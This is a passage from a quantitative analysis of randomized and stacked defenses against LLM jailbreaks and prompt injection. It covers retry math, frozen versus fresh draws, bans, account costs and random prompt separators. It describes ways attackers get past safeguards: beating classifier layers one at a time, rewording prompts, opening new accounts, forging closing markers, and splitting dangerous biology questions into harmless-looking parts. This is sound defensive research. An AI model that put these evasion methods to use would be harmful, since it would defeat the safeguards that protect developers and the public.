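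Choosing at random among k defenses multiplies the average number of attempts an attacker needs by at most k, compared with always using the best one. The developer must use at least one of the defenses for 1/k or more of requests. An attacker who always sends the best attack on that defense succeeds at least 1/k as often as if it were used alone, and so needs at most k times as many attempts. The best defense used alone requires at least as many attempts as the one attacked, so the limit also holds relative to the best defense.

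A mixture reaches the limit when its components are equally strong and have separate weaknesses, meaning that the best attack on each one never works on the others. If the components differ in strength but still have separate weaknesses, and the developer chooses the odds optimally, the expected number of attempts needed to break the mixture is the sum of the numbers needed to break each component alone. Suppose the best attack on A succeeds with probability 0.5 and the best attack on B with probability 0.1. Alone, A takes 2 attempts to break on average and B takes 10. The best mixture uses B five times out of six and takes 12. That is only 20 percent more than always using B, because A adds 2 attempts.

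The delay is similar if we count the attempts needed for a high chance of success instead of the average number needed. In the running example, an attacker needs 5 attempts to succeed with probability 0.95 if they know the defense, and 11 if they face the mixture. Software can make six extra attempts in seconds, so the delay matters mainly where attempts are limited or take a lot of money or effort.

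All of this assumes that the component in question can be beaten. If B never fails on a particular request but A always does, replacing B with an even mixture of the two lets an attacker succeed in two attempts on average.

### Comparison with stacking

In the weak-set example, stacking the two defenses lets through only the 10 percent of requests that are in both weak sets, and resending the same prompts doesn't raise that percentage. With enough retries, a mixture of the two lets through 40 percent.

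In the running example, if A and B fail independently, X beats the stack with probability 0.005 per attempt and 0.049 within ten attempts. The attacker needs 200 attempts on average, about 51 times as many as against the mixture. Even if the failures were as correlated as possible, so that X beat A whenever it beat B, the stack would do as well against X as B alone, and X would succeed within ten attempts with probability 0.096.

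Each added component helps a stack much more than it helps a mixture. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, studies cyberattacks in general and considers n layers of defense, each of which an attempt passes with probability p. If layers and attempts are all independent, at least one of N attempts passes every layer with probability

1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If layers and attempts are independent and each layer fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets past all n layers is roughly N × p^n when that chance is small. Each new layer therefore lets the defender withstand 1/p times as many attempts at the same risk. In Lohn's example, each layer fails 43 percent of the time. Ten layers keep the chance of a breach at about 0.001 against five attempts, and by the same formula 25 layers would keep it below that against a million. By contrast,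 a mixture of 25 components could delay the attacker by a factor of at most 25.

The stack has less of this advantage if the attacker can learn. Lohn also considers an attacker who, once past a layer, knows how to pass it every time. This attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before beating n layers. With two layers and p = 0.02, that is 98 failures, compared with an average of 2,500 attempts for an attacker who has to beat both layers at once by luck. A mixture of two components with separate weaknesses of 0.02 would take 100 attempts, so a stack that can be broken one layer at a time is about as easy to beat as the mixture.

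McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) carried out such a staged attack in *STACK*. They protected Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, with an input classifier and an output classifier. An attack that rephrased requests persuasively, with 40 tries per request, never succeeded on a set of especially dangerous requests. They then searched for a way past each component separately and combined the results, which raised the success rate to 71 percent. This attacker could see which component had blocked a request. An attack prepared on a different pipeline, without access to the target, still succeeded 33 percent of the time. Hiding which component refused would therefore make such attacks harder but not prevent them.

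The other weakness is that attacks on a whole stack succeed more often than the overlap of its weak sets suggests. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack from the six weaker safeguards in their set. Attackers who targeted each safeguard separately beat all six on 47 percent of requests, but attackers who targeted the whole stack succeeded on 57 percent. Some of that gap may be luck, since a request drops out of the overlap if any one of the six separate attacks happens to fail. The stack was still safer than its strongest member, which attackers beat on 65 percent of requests. A mixture of the six couldn't have kept a persistent attacker's success rate below the rate against its weakest member, about 75 percent.

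### What stacking costs

A mixture of equal-sized components takes as much compute as one of them, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) point out for image classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. A stack takes the sum of its components' compute, minus whatever it saves by stopping at the first refusal.

In Luo and Han's results, the benefit of extra layers fell quickly. Llama Guard, used alone to check answers, cut attack success by 67.0 percent on average, and WildGuard cut it by 70.8 percent. Together they cut it by 83.7 percent, where we would expect roughly 90 percent if they had failed independently. Adding two more classifiers doubled the number of models to run but raised the reduction only to 87.6 percent. These numbers already include retries, because Luo and Han counted a request as lost if any attempt within a budget of 5 to 80 succeeded. A mixture of Llama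 Guard and WildGuard would need about half as much compute as running both, but with enough retries it could not cut attack success by more than the 67.0 percent that Llama Guard achieves alone.

The stack also refuses every harmless request that any of its components would refuse. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards, compared with an expected 81 if their errors had been independent. Overlapping errors therefore reduce the number of harmless requests refused, but they also weaken the stack against attacks. The assembled stack refused 83 harmless prompts, slightly more than the 81 expected with independent errors, so the reduction disappeared.

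Free retries also help honest users of a mixture. Someone whose harmless request is wrongly refused can resend it and draw another component, so with enough retries the mixture refuses only what every component refuses. Two of the seven safeguards blocked no harmless prompts, and the model itself refused 8 of the 100, so an honest user who keeps retrying would end up with about 8 refusals, compared with 20 on the first attempt.

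Free retries undermine the earlier case for mixing when the developer caps wrongful refusals. If the filters give the same verdict every time, the mixture stays halfway between the stack and the unanimous rule only for users who send each request once. For users who keep retrying, it is as lenient as the unanimous rule, and attackers are more likely than other users to keep retrying.

### Freezing the draw

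Retries do most of their damage because the defense makes a new random draw each time, so the developer could draw once and keep the result. Against an attacker who resubmits one unchanged input, this is never worse on average than making a new draw for each attempt.

The reason is the shape of the retry formula. As s increases, 1 − (1 − s)^N rises steeply and then flattens. Jensen's inequality states that, for a curve like this, the average of its values at several points is at most its value at the average point. With a frozen draw, the attacker faces one component throughout, and the expected success is the average of the components' curves. With fresh draws, the attacker faces the average component every time, and the expected success is the curve at the average s. So, writing pᵢ for the probability of drawing component i and sᵢ for the attack's success against it,

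Σ pᵢ[1 − (1 − sᵢ)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − Σ pᵢsᵢ)^N

The two sides are equal for a single attempt, or if the attack works equally well against every component. For ten attempts with X, the left side is 0.547 and the right side is 0.947. In the weak-set example, the attacker's average success rate stays at 25 percent for any number of retries if the draw is frozen, but rises to 40 percent with fresh draws.

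*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* argues that randomness lets an attacker gain by resubmitting an input, an advantage it calls the "Nag Factor". The argument covers classifiers whose verdict is fixed once their random seed is fixed. If a randomized classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it gets all N resubmissions right with probability p^N, while the same classifier with a frozen seed gets either all N right or all N wrong. The paper states that the frozen version is guaranteed to do at least as well. This is true on average over the choice of seed but not for every input, because the frozen version may get a particular input wrong every time.

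Zhang and colleagues found a related effect in SAGE, which takes its verdict from the model it protects. When that model samples, SAGE unintentionally draws a fresh verdict on every attempt. Across four models, turning sampling off eliminated a share of SAGE's losses that was 29 to 82 percentage points larger than the share it eliminated for the same model without a defense. For a similar defense that takes its verdict from a separate model at temperature 0, the difference was between −5 and 25 points. The researchers recommend screening requests in a separate, deterministic step, though they did not measure how much delay this would add or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

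### Attackers who change the prompt

Jensen's inequality covers an attacker who sends the same input every time, but real attackers reword their inputs. Suppose the attacker in the running example splits ten attempts equally between X and Y.

| Ten attempts | Frozen draw | Fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| X ten times | 0.547 | 0.947 |
| X five times and Y five times | 0.970 | 0.947 |

The frozen draw is now slightly worse for the developer than fresh draws. Whichever defense the developer drew, half of the attempts use the attack that works against it, and at least one of those five is almost certain to succeed. With fresh draws, the number of attempts that use the right attack varies by chance and is sometimes small.

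Whether a frozen draw protects better than fresh draws depends on whether the attempts tend to work against the same components. For two attempts, freezing the draw raises the chance that both fail by exactly the covariance between their success probabilities across components. Two copies of X have a covariance of 0.060, so freezing helps the defender, while X and Y have a covariance of −0.060, so freezing hurts the defender by the same amount. An attacker whose variants are all similar gains little from varying them, but one with a few very different methods can do better against a frozen draw than against fresh ones.

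Even against a single defense that never changes, an attacker has many prompt variations to try. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues compared an attacker who sent the same prompt a hundred times with one who scrambled letters and changed capitals each time but kept the same underlying disguise. Against a classifier, the first attacker succeeded on 13 of 100 requests and the second on 57. They attribute the difference to how many separate probes reach the classifier's decision boundary.

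A defense could tie the random draw to the content of the request, so that small changes don't produce a new draw. This requires recognizing when two prompts are versions of the same request. Zhang and colleagues tried standardizing characters, capitals and spacing before the prompt reached the classifier, but this failed to merge any of the scrambled variants. A more capable program might recognize them, but it would probably also be a better filter than the ones it was helping.

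Attackers who search by trial and error also gain from consistent answers. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) tested a defense that trains several models on different subsets of the input's features and answers each query with any one of them. Randomizing the answers misled attackers who were learning from their probes and cut their effective attack rate by 22.9 percent on average. The paper on the Nag Factor recommends against randomness in settings where the attacker already knows the whole defense, but it notes that randomness has been shown to hinder attackers who can only send queries. It also says that a defense with a known, fixed seed should in principle be easier to attack, although for one of its defenses the difference disappeared in testing.

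The case for freezing the random draw is therefore strongest against attackers who resend or lightly edit a failed prompt. It is weakest against attackers who have several distinct methods, or who can use consistent answers to work out which defense they face. An attacker can combine these approaches in one session, and neither frozen nor fresh draws are better against all attackers.

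## Theory: when the random choice is made and what the attacker can learn

An attacker who knows how often the service randomly selects a component can choose attacks accordingly. Resending the same prompt works well if the service makes a new selection for each attempt, but badly if the selection stays fixed. A fair comparison therefore tests each selection method against the sequence of attacks that defeats it in the fewest attempts.

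### Fixed and fresh draws in numbers

If the defense makes a new random draw for each attempt, the attacker in the running example needs 1/0.255, or 3.92, attempts on average to succeed, and learns nothing about the next draw from a failure.

When the draw is fixed, the attacker learns from each failure which defense is more likely to be running. Suppose the attacker tries X first and it fails. X fails half the time against A and 99 percent of the time against B, so the probability that the service is running A drops from 0.5 to 0.336, and Y becomes the better choice. If Y also fails, the probability returns to exactly 0.5. The best plan is therefore to alternate between X and Y.

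Let R be the average number of attempts still needed when the next attack in the sequence is the right one for the defense in use, and W the number when it is the wrong one. Then

R = 1 + 0.5W and W = 1 + 0.99R

which gives R = 2.97 and W = 3.94. The opening attack is the right one half the time, so the average is 3.46. Fresh draws make the attacker's work only 13 percent longer. Most of the delay comes from not knowing the defense at the outset, since an attacker who does know it needs 2 attempts.

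The comparison is simpler when there are k defenses and each one always falls to its own attack and never to any other. If the defense is drawn once and kept, the attacker can try the k attacks in turn without repeating any. The first success is equally likely to come on any attempt from the first to the kth, so it takes (k + 1)/2 attempts on average. If the defense is redrawn before every attempt, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/k, and the first success takes k attempts on average. With two defenses the averages are 1.5 and 2, and with ten they are 5.5 and 10. The ratio between them approaches two as k grows but stays below it.

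Redrawing the defense gives even that modest advantage only if each failure rules out a defense. If the right attack works only with probability s, the attacker may have to go through the list several times, and needs k/s − (k − 1)/2 attempts on average against a fixed draw and k/s against fresh draws. The gap is (k − 1)/2 attempts for any s, so redrawing noticeably slows a well-equipped attacker only when the attacks are reliable. With ten defenses and attacks that work 1 percent of the time, the averages are 995.5 and 1,000 attempts.

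### What an attacker can carry over

An attacker who has only X is much worse off with a fixed draw. There is a 50% chance that the service runs A, where X takes 2 attempts on average, and a 50% chance that it runs B, where X takes 100, so the overall average is 51 attempts. With fresh draws, the average is 3.92.

Now suppose the attacker has both X and Y, and the wording of a refusal shows which defense produced it. Against a fixed draw, the attacker learns the defense from the first failure and then needs 2 more attempts on average. The overall average is 2.49 attempts because the first attempt sometimes succeeds. With fresh draws, learning the defense doesn't help, because the next request gets a new draw.

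The same thing happens more slowly when the attacker wants help with several harmful requests. After X succeeds once against a fixed draw, the chance that the service is running A is about 98 percent. If X works equally well on all the requests, each further one then takes a little over 2 attempts.

| Attacker in the running example | Average attempts, fixed draw | Average attempts, fresh draws |
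|---|---|---|
| Has X and Y, wants one success | 3.46 | 3.92 |
| Has only X, wants one success | 51 | 3.92 |
| Has X and Y, sees which defense refused | 2.49 | 3.92 |
| Has X and Y, wants help with ten requests | about 22 | 39 |

With a draw per account, unlike a draw per period, what one attacker learns is useless to the next. But an attacker who can open accounts freely can escape an unlucky draw by sending X once from each new account, which brings the expected number of attempts back down from 51 to 3.92. Opening new accounts may be expensive or difficult, particularly after a ban.

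If the service draws one component for all users each period, for example each day, extra accounts don't produce a new draw. But one attacker can find the component and tell the others what works for the rest of the period. Shortening the period helps less than one might expect. If the service redraws after every two attempts, the attacker in the running example still needs 3.46 attempts on average, because the odds are even again by then anyway. Redrawing after every three attempts raises the average to 3.55. The developer gets the full 3.92 only by drawing on every request.

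### Randomized memory layout

The same arithmetic applies to address-space layout randomization, a well-known defense in computer security that most operating systems now use. Many attacks on software exploit a bug that lets the attacker overwrite the address a program will jump to next. The attacker then needs to know where useful code sits in memory. The defense puts the parts of a program at random locations, so the attacker has to guess.

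Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux machine with this protection. The server had no known bug of the right kind, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle module. The system placed the library they needed at one of 65,536 positions. Each probe tested one guess for the position of a function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, and the server started a replacement with the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Over ten trials, the attack took 29 to 810 seconds, averaging 216.

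This is a fixed draw with k = 65,536, so the attacker needs about 32,768 probes on average. If the system chose a new layout after every probe, the average would be 65,536. Shacham and colleagues conclude that redrawing, however often, at most doubles the attacker's work, which is equivalent to adding one bit of randomness. A site that spreads requests over many servers, each with its own layout, gets the same factor of two. They add that frequent redrawing limits the damage when a layout leaks some other way, which matches the third row of the table above.

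A critic on the security mailing list Dailydave objected that the attack time of 216 seconds depended on a server that accepted 150 connections at once, which other programs would not do. The objection is fair, and Shacham and colleagues say the number of simultaneous processes limited their speed. But a slower server would lengthen attacks on fixed and fresh layouts by the same factor, so the ratio between them would not change.

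Enlarging the set of possible layouts works far better than redrawing the layout. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits available, and guessing 40 bits at the speed of their attack would take more than a century on average.

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, asked when it helps to keep changing a secret while the system runs. Changing the secret does nothing against attacks that don't need it, such as those that exploit a flaw in the program's logic, or against attacks that trick the program into applying the secret to the attacker's own data. Against guessing, it at most doubles the attacker's expected time. If an attacker extracts the secret with one message and uses it in a second, changing the secret helps only if the change comes between the two, and software can build the second message almost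 at once.

Changing the secret helps most against an attacker who learns it piece by piece. In an example from Evans and colleagues, the secret is four bytes long and the attacker can confirm each byte separately, so 1,024 probes are always enough. If the system changes the secret after every four probes, the attacker must guess all four bytes correctly on the first try, a chance of about one in 4.3 billion. Evans and colleagues call a change every 100 probes ineffective because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90 percent. By their formula, though, reaching 90 percent takes roughly 250,000 probes, far more than the 1,024 that suffice if the secret never changes.

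Similarly, fresh random draws can mislead jailbreak attacks that refine a prompt over many queries. The factor of two applies to an attacker who already has a finished attack for every component and only has to guess which one to send. It gives little information about how long those attacks take to develop, and the model developer may gain more at that stage.

### Private information and repeated games

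A fixed draw is private information that the developer holds over a series of rounds. Game theorists have studied this situation since the early 1960s. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analyzed it at that time in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

Renault (2018) gives an example in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. A fair coin decides which of two games the players play, and only player 1 sees the result. In game *a*, player 1 gets 1 by choosing Top when player 2 chooses Left. In game *b*, player 1 gets 1 by choosing Bottom when player 2 chooses Right. Player 1 gets 0 for every other combination. The players repeat the same game indefinitely, see each other's moves, and care about the average payoff per round.

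If there were only one round, player 1 should use the information, choosing Top in game *a* and Bottom in game *b*, and would earn 1/2 on average. In a long game, that choice shows player 2 which game it is, and from the second round on player 2 can hold player 1 to zero. Player 1 does better to ignore the coin and choose Top or Bottom at random in every round, which earns 1/4 per round, and no strategy earns more in the long run.

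The function u(p) is the value of the game when neither player knows the state and both assign probabilities p to the possible states. Aumann and Maschler showed that when one player is informed, the long-run value of the game is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Player 1, the informed player, can therefore release some information once, at the start, but must then play as if uninformed. Sometimes a partial release is best. In another of Renault's examples, revealing everything and revealing nothing both earn zero, while an opening move that indicates the true state three times out of four earns 1 per round.

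The proof works because player 1 has only limited information to reveal. With two equally likely states, player 2's belief in either one can shift by at most 1/(2√T) per round on average over T rounds, which is 0.05 for 100 rounds. Player 1 can profit from the information only by acting on it, which shifts player 2's belief. The average extra profit per round therefore approaches zero as T grows.

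The developer with a fixed draw has the same dilemma. Defense A is useful in the mixture because it stops Y and B doesn't, but that difference also lets the attacker identify A by seeing which attacks work. The developer can make refusals look alike and take the same time, but can't hide whether an attack worked. In the coin example, Player 1's best strategy is to ignore the private information and make a new random choice every round, which resembles a fresh draw.

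The formula itself doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because it averages payoffs over many rounds. A few bad rounds don't affect a long-run average, so player 1 can accept them early on while giving information away. A jailbreaker stops at the first success, and a success in round one is as bad for the developer as a success in round fifty. In the running example, the attacker eventually succeeds under either kind of draw. The two draws differ only in how soon that happens, which a long-run theory doesn't capture.

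Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extended part of the result beyond averages. They proved that the concave function still gives the most that the informed player can guarantee, provided that changing any finite number of rounds leaves the payoff the same. "At least one attempt succeeded" fails that condition, because turning one failure into a success can make it true. They cite an example by Sorin in which the payoff also fails the condition. There the formula gives the wrong answer, and the game has no value because the informed player can't guarantee as much as the other player would have to concede.

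### Secrets too large to guess

When a system picks one of two or ten defenses at random, its secret is which one it picked, and the attacker has few possibilities to guess from. Other defenses pick their secret from much larger sets, and recent work on prompt injection has tried both small and large sets. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model is handling, such as an article it is supposed to summarize, so that the model follows them instead of doing the developer's task.

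Developers often put markers around the untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can write the closing one into the text, so that whatever follows appears to come from the developer. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing the pair of markers, or separators, at random for each request. They produced 84 separators by repeatedly having a language model vary the ones that had resisted attack best.

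Suppose the attacker knows all n separators but not which one the service has drawn, and guesses one. If P is the average chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess, the chance of a breach is

1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × P

With 100 separators and P at 5 percent, this gives 5.95 percent. With 1,000 separators and P at 1 percent, it gives 1.099 percent. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the lower P, because 1,000 separators with P still at 5 percent would give 5.095 percent. At that P, no number of separators could bring the figure below 5 percent.

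The 1/n term also assumes one guess per attempt. An attacker might fit several closing markers into one text, perhaps all 84, though models might not be fooled by this. Similarly, attackers facing randomized memory layouts pad their code with harmless instructions so that many different addresses lead to it. Evans and colleagues estimate that this can remove up to seven bits of randomness.

In the main test, Wang and colleagues ran 1,200 injection attempts five times each against a summarizing agent built on each of four models. The attacks succeeded 1.83 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.92 percent on GPT-4, 4.28 percent on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. These figures mostly estimate P, because the attacks came from earlier research and none was designed to guess a separator. Role-playing prompts, which don't depend on the separators at all, succeeded 33.4 percent of the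 time on Llama. The fixed part of the defense also mattered a great deal. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 with the same separators, five wordings of the instruction about them gave attack success rates from 21 to 95 percent.

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the fixed list of 84 separators with a new pair of markers for every request. The list is public, and a separator that leaks in a model's answer remains valid whenever the service draws it again. In 100 requests, one separator came up eight times. The new method hashes the time, a session identifier and a random number, and puts 96 bits of the result into each marker. Someone who can read all three inputs in the service's logs could recompute the markers, so the paper recommends adding a secret key.

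On Llama-3.3-70B, a prompt written in altered spelling with a note of urgency succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts against the fixed list and 38 of 100 against the new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same prompt succeeded 45 and 38 times, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

The drop on Llama probably has little to do with secrecy. No separator leaked in any of those runs, and the attack was a fixed text that didn't try to match one. Long markers with explicit labels did best in the 2025 tests, and the new markers are of that type, so they may simply have made the boundary clearer to the model. Dorzhiev and Liu didn't test a single unchanging marker in the new style, which would help to settle the question.

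Their results on leaks bear more directly on when the random choice is made. One prompt that imitated boundary markers got the model to repeat the real ones in 47 percent of attempts with the fixed list and in none with the new markers, although the injection failed in both cases. When another prompt asked for the markers directly, the model repeated them every time in both versions. A leaked marker from the fixed list will come up again, whereas no later request will use a leaked new one.

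A 96-bit marker has so many possible values that guessing it would take more than a trillion years on average, even at a billion guesses a second. Drawing a new marker makes a leaked one useless. Neither measure affects an attack that persuades the model to follow instructions wherever they appear, because that attack works equally well with any marker. At a success rate of 38 in 100, such an attacker needs fewer than three attempts on average, if attempts are independent.

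A large secret therefore protects only against attacks that have to match it, and most jailbreaks don't have to. The jailbreaker is usually the user, whose request belongs between the markers, and the model can comply without the request escaping them. SmoothLLM can also scramble a prompt in an enormous number of ways, but a prompt that survives 70 percent of them will usually succeed even if the attacker doesn't know which ones were used. Choosing at random among classifiers with different weaknesses does force the attacker to match the choice, but a developer can build and run only a handful of them, so a few guesses are enough.

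## Theory: prices, attempt limits and bans

A few guesses are enough to get past a randomized defense only if the attacker can keep trying after a failure. Services charge for use, limit how much each customer can send, and close accounts they suspect of misuse. Each of these penalizes failed attempts, and the value of randomizing depends on how large the penalty is.

### Paying for each attempt

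Suppose the attacker spends c, in money or effort, on each attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability s regardless of earlier attempts. The attacker then needs 1/s attempts on average, so one success takes c/s on average. In the running example, that is 2c for an attacker who knows which single defense is in use and 3.92c for one who faces the mixture.

An attacker who values the harmful help at more than c/s should keep trying until an attempt succeeds, because a failure doesn't change the odds of the next one. The single defense already deters attackers who would gain less than 2c, so the mixture additionally deters only those who would gain between 2c and 3.92c. Attackers who would gain more will attack either defense.

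At one cent per attempt, the range runs from 2 to 4 cents, and probably no attacker falls within it. The range matters more when the components are strong. If each of two defenses can be beaten only by its own attack, which succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the range runs from $10 to $20. Since a mixture of k components multiplies the average number of attempts needed by at most k, the top of the range is at most k times the bottom.

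*TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, applies the same calculation to experiments. It divides the average amount spent per request by the share of requests on which the attack worked, then compares the result with the cost of attacking the undefended model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calculates a dollar cost from the price per answer and the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker expects to try. If no attack succeeds in testing, the formula gives an infinite cost, so the leaderboard reports a lower limit. For example, 300 failures in a row are compatible with an s of up to about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the lower limit on the cost of a success is about 100c.

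The price also affects when an attacker gives up, if some requests can never succeed. In the earlier weak-set example, 60 percent of requests never get past the even mixture. After one refusal, the next attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and after two refusals, 5.6 percent. An attacker who values a success at 15c stops after two attempts, because a third would bring in only 0.83c on average. The success rate is then 32.5 percent, compared with 40 percent under unlimited attempts. The mixture is still worse than B alone, which would hold the same attacker to 20 percent.

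An attacker can also practice where attempts are cheap. *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) measures the expected number of queries before the first success, and uses a separate model to rank candidate prompts so that the most promising go first. Ranking raises the success probability of the attempts the attacker pays for, but it cannot reveal which component the service will draw. The mixture's factor of at most k therefore remains even when practice lowers c/s.

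### A limit on attempts

With an attempt limit of K, the attacker's probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^K. At K = 3, that is 0.587 against the mixture and 0.875 against a single defense.

The mixture lets the developer allow more attempts at the same risk. Seven attempts against the mixture succeed with probability 0.873, about the same as three against a single defense. If s is the probability that one attempt succeeds, the ratio of allowed attempts at equal risk is log(1 − s) for the single defense divided by log(1 − s) for the mixture, which here is 2.35. The number of allowed attempts may be the more useful measure, since a limit of seven annoys honest users less than a limit of three.

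The timing of the draw matters more here than it did for the average number of attempts. If the service draws one defense and keeps it, the attacker's best strategy is to alternate X and Y, which succeeds within three attempts with probability 0.631. Drawing a new defense for each attempt lowers that probability to 0.587.

A limit helps only if it is small compared with 1/s. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* considers s = 0.01, where one attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, 90 attempts about 60 percent and 400 about 98 percent. A limit of 90 would restrain that attacker somewhat, but would do almost nothing in the running example, where 20 attempts are nearly always enough. Many limits also reset each day or month, so they only delay an attacker who can wait, and the mixture multiplies that delay by at most k.

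### Bans

A ban is a limit of unpredictable length. Suppose each failed attempt closes the account with probability b, and let w be the chance that the attacker succeeds before that happens. The first attempt succeeds with probability s. With probability (1 − s)(1 − b) it fails but the account survives, and the attacker is back at the start. So

w = s + (1 − s)(1 − b)w

and solving for w gives

w = s / (s + (1 − s)b)

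| Ban probability b | Success before a ban, single defense | Success before a ban, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.255 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.406 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.774 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.972 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At b = 1, the attacker gets one attempt, and the mixture gives the full gain of the one-shot game. At b = 0, the attacker can retry without penalty, and the gain disappears. The mixture still keeps its whole gain when half of all failures lead to a ban (the gap is 0.26, slightly more than at b = 1), but it keeps only about half when one in ten do, and almost none when one in a hundred do.

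The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of success before a ban are the odds of success on one attempt, s/(1 − s), divided by b. Mixing A and B cuts these odds to about a third, whatever b is. But when bans are rare, the odds of success against a single defense are so high that cutting them to a third, say from 100:1 to 34:1, still leaves success nearly certain.

If every failure closes the account, drawing the defense at random once per account works exactly like drawing it for each request, because no account can try again after a failure. Drawing it once for all users over a period is weaker, since the attacker can use what a failure revealed when trying again from another account.

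### The price of a new account

A banned attacker can open another account. Let a be what an account costs, in money, in effort or in the trouble of finding another phone number. The attacker pays a once to begin, c for each of 1/s attempts, and a again for each ban. There are (1 − s)/s failures on average before the first success, and a share b of them leads to a ban. A success therefore costs

a + (c + a(1 − s)b)/s

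With a = 100, c = 1 and b = 1, the cost is 202 against a single defense and 396 against the mixture.

| Account price a | Ban probability b | Cost of a success, single defense | Cost of a success, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 202 | 396 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 112 | 133 |
| 100 | 0 | 102 | 104 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7.84 |
| 0 | any | 2 | 3.92 |

If accounts are free, bans change nothing, and the table's last row repeats the price-per-query result. Randomizing is highly valuable only when accounts are expensive and bans are frequent. If an account costs 100 and every failure leads to a ban, the mixture adds 194 to the cost of a success. If only one failure in ten leads to a ban, it adds 21.

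Unlike a higher price per query, a price per account falls mainly on people who keep losing accounts, because an honest customer pays it once. But the price is hard to keep high. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defense for image classifiers that cancels an account when its queries look too much alike. The best attack it reports needed 97 accounts to produce one manipulated image. An attacker who somehow knew when an alarm was near could avoid it by sending 10,000 random queries each time, but the paper estimates that this would raise the bill from about $20 to about $1,500.

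Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, call that account-based defense trivial to break because fake accounts cost an attacker almost nothing. To avoid this weakness, *Blacklight* (2020) compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects similar ones without banning anyone. For jailbreaks, this would require recognizing the same request under two different disguises, which Zhang and colleagues' text clean-up failed to do.

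Research on online communities studies the same problem under the name "whitewashing", where a member with a bad reputation leaves and returns under a new name. In the model in *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011), punishment works only if a new identity costs a member more than they would gain from a clean record. Treating newcomers well benefits the community but gives members more reason to leave and rejoin. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes giving newcomers the best standing that still makes rejoining unprofitable.

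A model developer could do something similar by running the full stack for new accounts and a cheaper mixture for established ones. An attacker would then need weeks of ordinary use to reach the weaker defense, and would have to start over after a ban. Honest new users would be wrongly refused more often.

### Goals that need many successes

Some attackers want more than one answer. They might need each step of a long procedure, or a steady supply of fraudulent messages. After a success the attacker faces the same odds as before, so the chance of m successes before a ban is w^m. At b = 0.1:

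| Successes needed | Single defense | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.774 |
| 3 | 0.751 | 0.463 |
| 10 | 0.386 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.149 | 0.006 |

The mixture cuts the attacker's chance of one success by about 15 percent and of ten successes by 80 percent, because the reduction in w compounds with each success the attacker needs.

This requires drawing a new defense for each attempt. If each account keeps the same defense, the attacker learns which one it is from the first success, and the chance of ten successes is about 0.34, close to the 0.386 for a single defense.

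It also requires that a ban destroy the attacker's progress. An attacker collecting instructions keeps the steps already obtained and buys another account. Ten successes then cost a + 10(c + a(1 − s)b)/s. With a = 100, c = 1 and b = 0.1, this is 220 against a single defense and 431 against the mixture, compared with 112 and 133 for one success. The mixture's advantage is still larger for ten successes than for one, but it is only roughly a factor of two, compared with five in the table.

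Copying a model by querying it takes a great many answers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) mentions a detector that forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. A detector like this can seriously hinder an attacker who needs thousands of answers, even if it would barely inconvenience one who needs a single answer.

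Attackers can respond by making each question look innocent. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) had a weak model without safeguards split dangerous biology questions into harmless-looking ones, send those to a stronger model, and assemble the answers. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the original questions correctly. The splitting attack answered 50.6 percent correctly, even though GPT-5 refused about half of the smaller questions. A developer can hardly ban people for such refusals, because ordinary students ask similar questions. So b is low for these attackers, and mixing does little to stop them. Brown and colleagues suggest judging a user's whole history, which assumes that the user stays on one account.

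### Checking a random share of requests

The ban formula also applies to a common design in which a cheap defense handles every request and an expensive checker examines a random share q of them. Suppose the checker recognizes every jailbreak attempt it sees, whether or not the cheap defense would have stopped it, then blocks the answer and closes the account. An attempt succeeds with probability (1 − q)s and ends in a ban with probability q, so the chance of success before a ban is

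(1 − q)s / ((1 − q)s + q)

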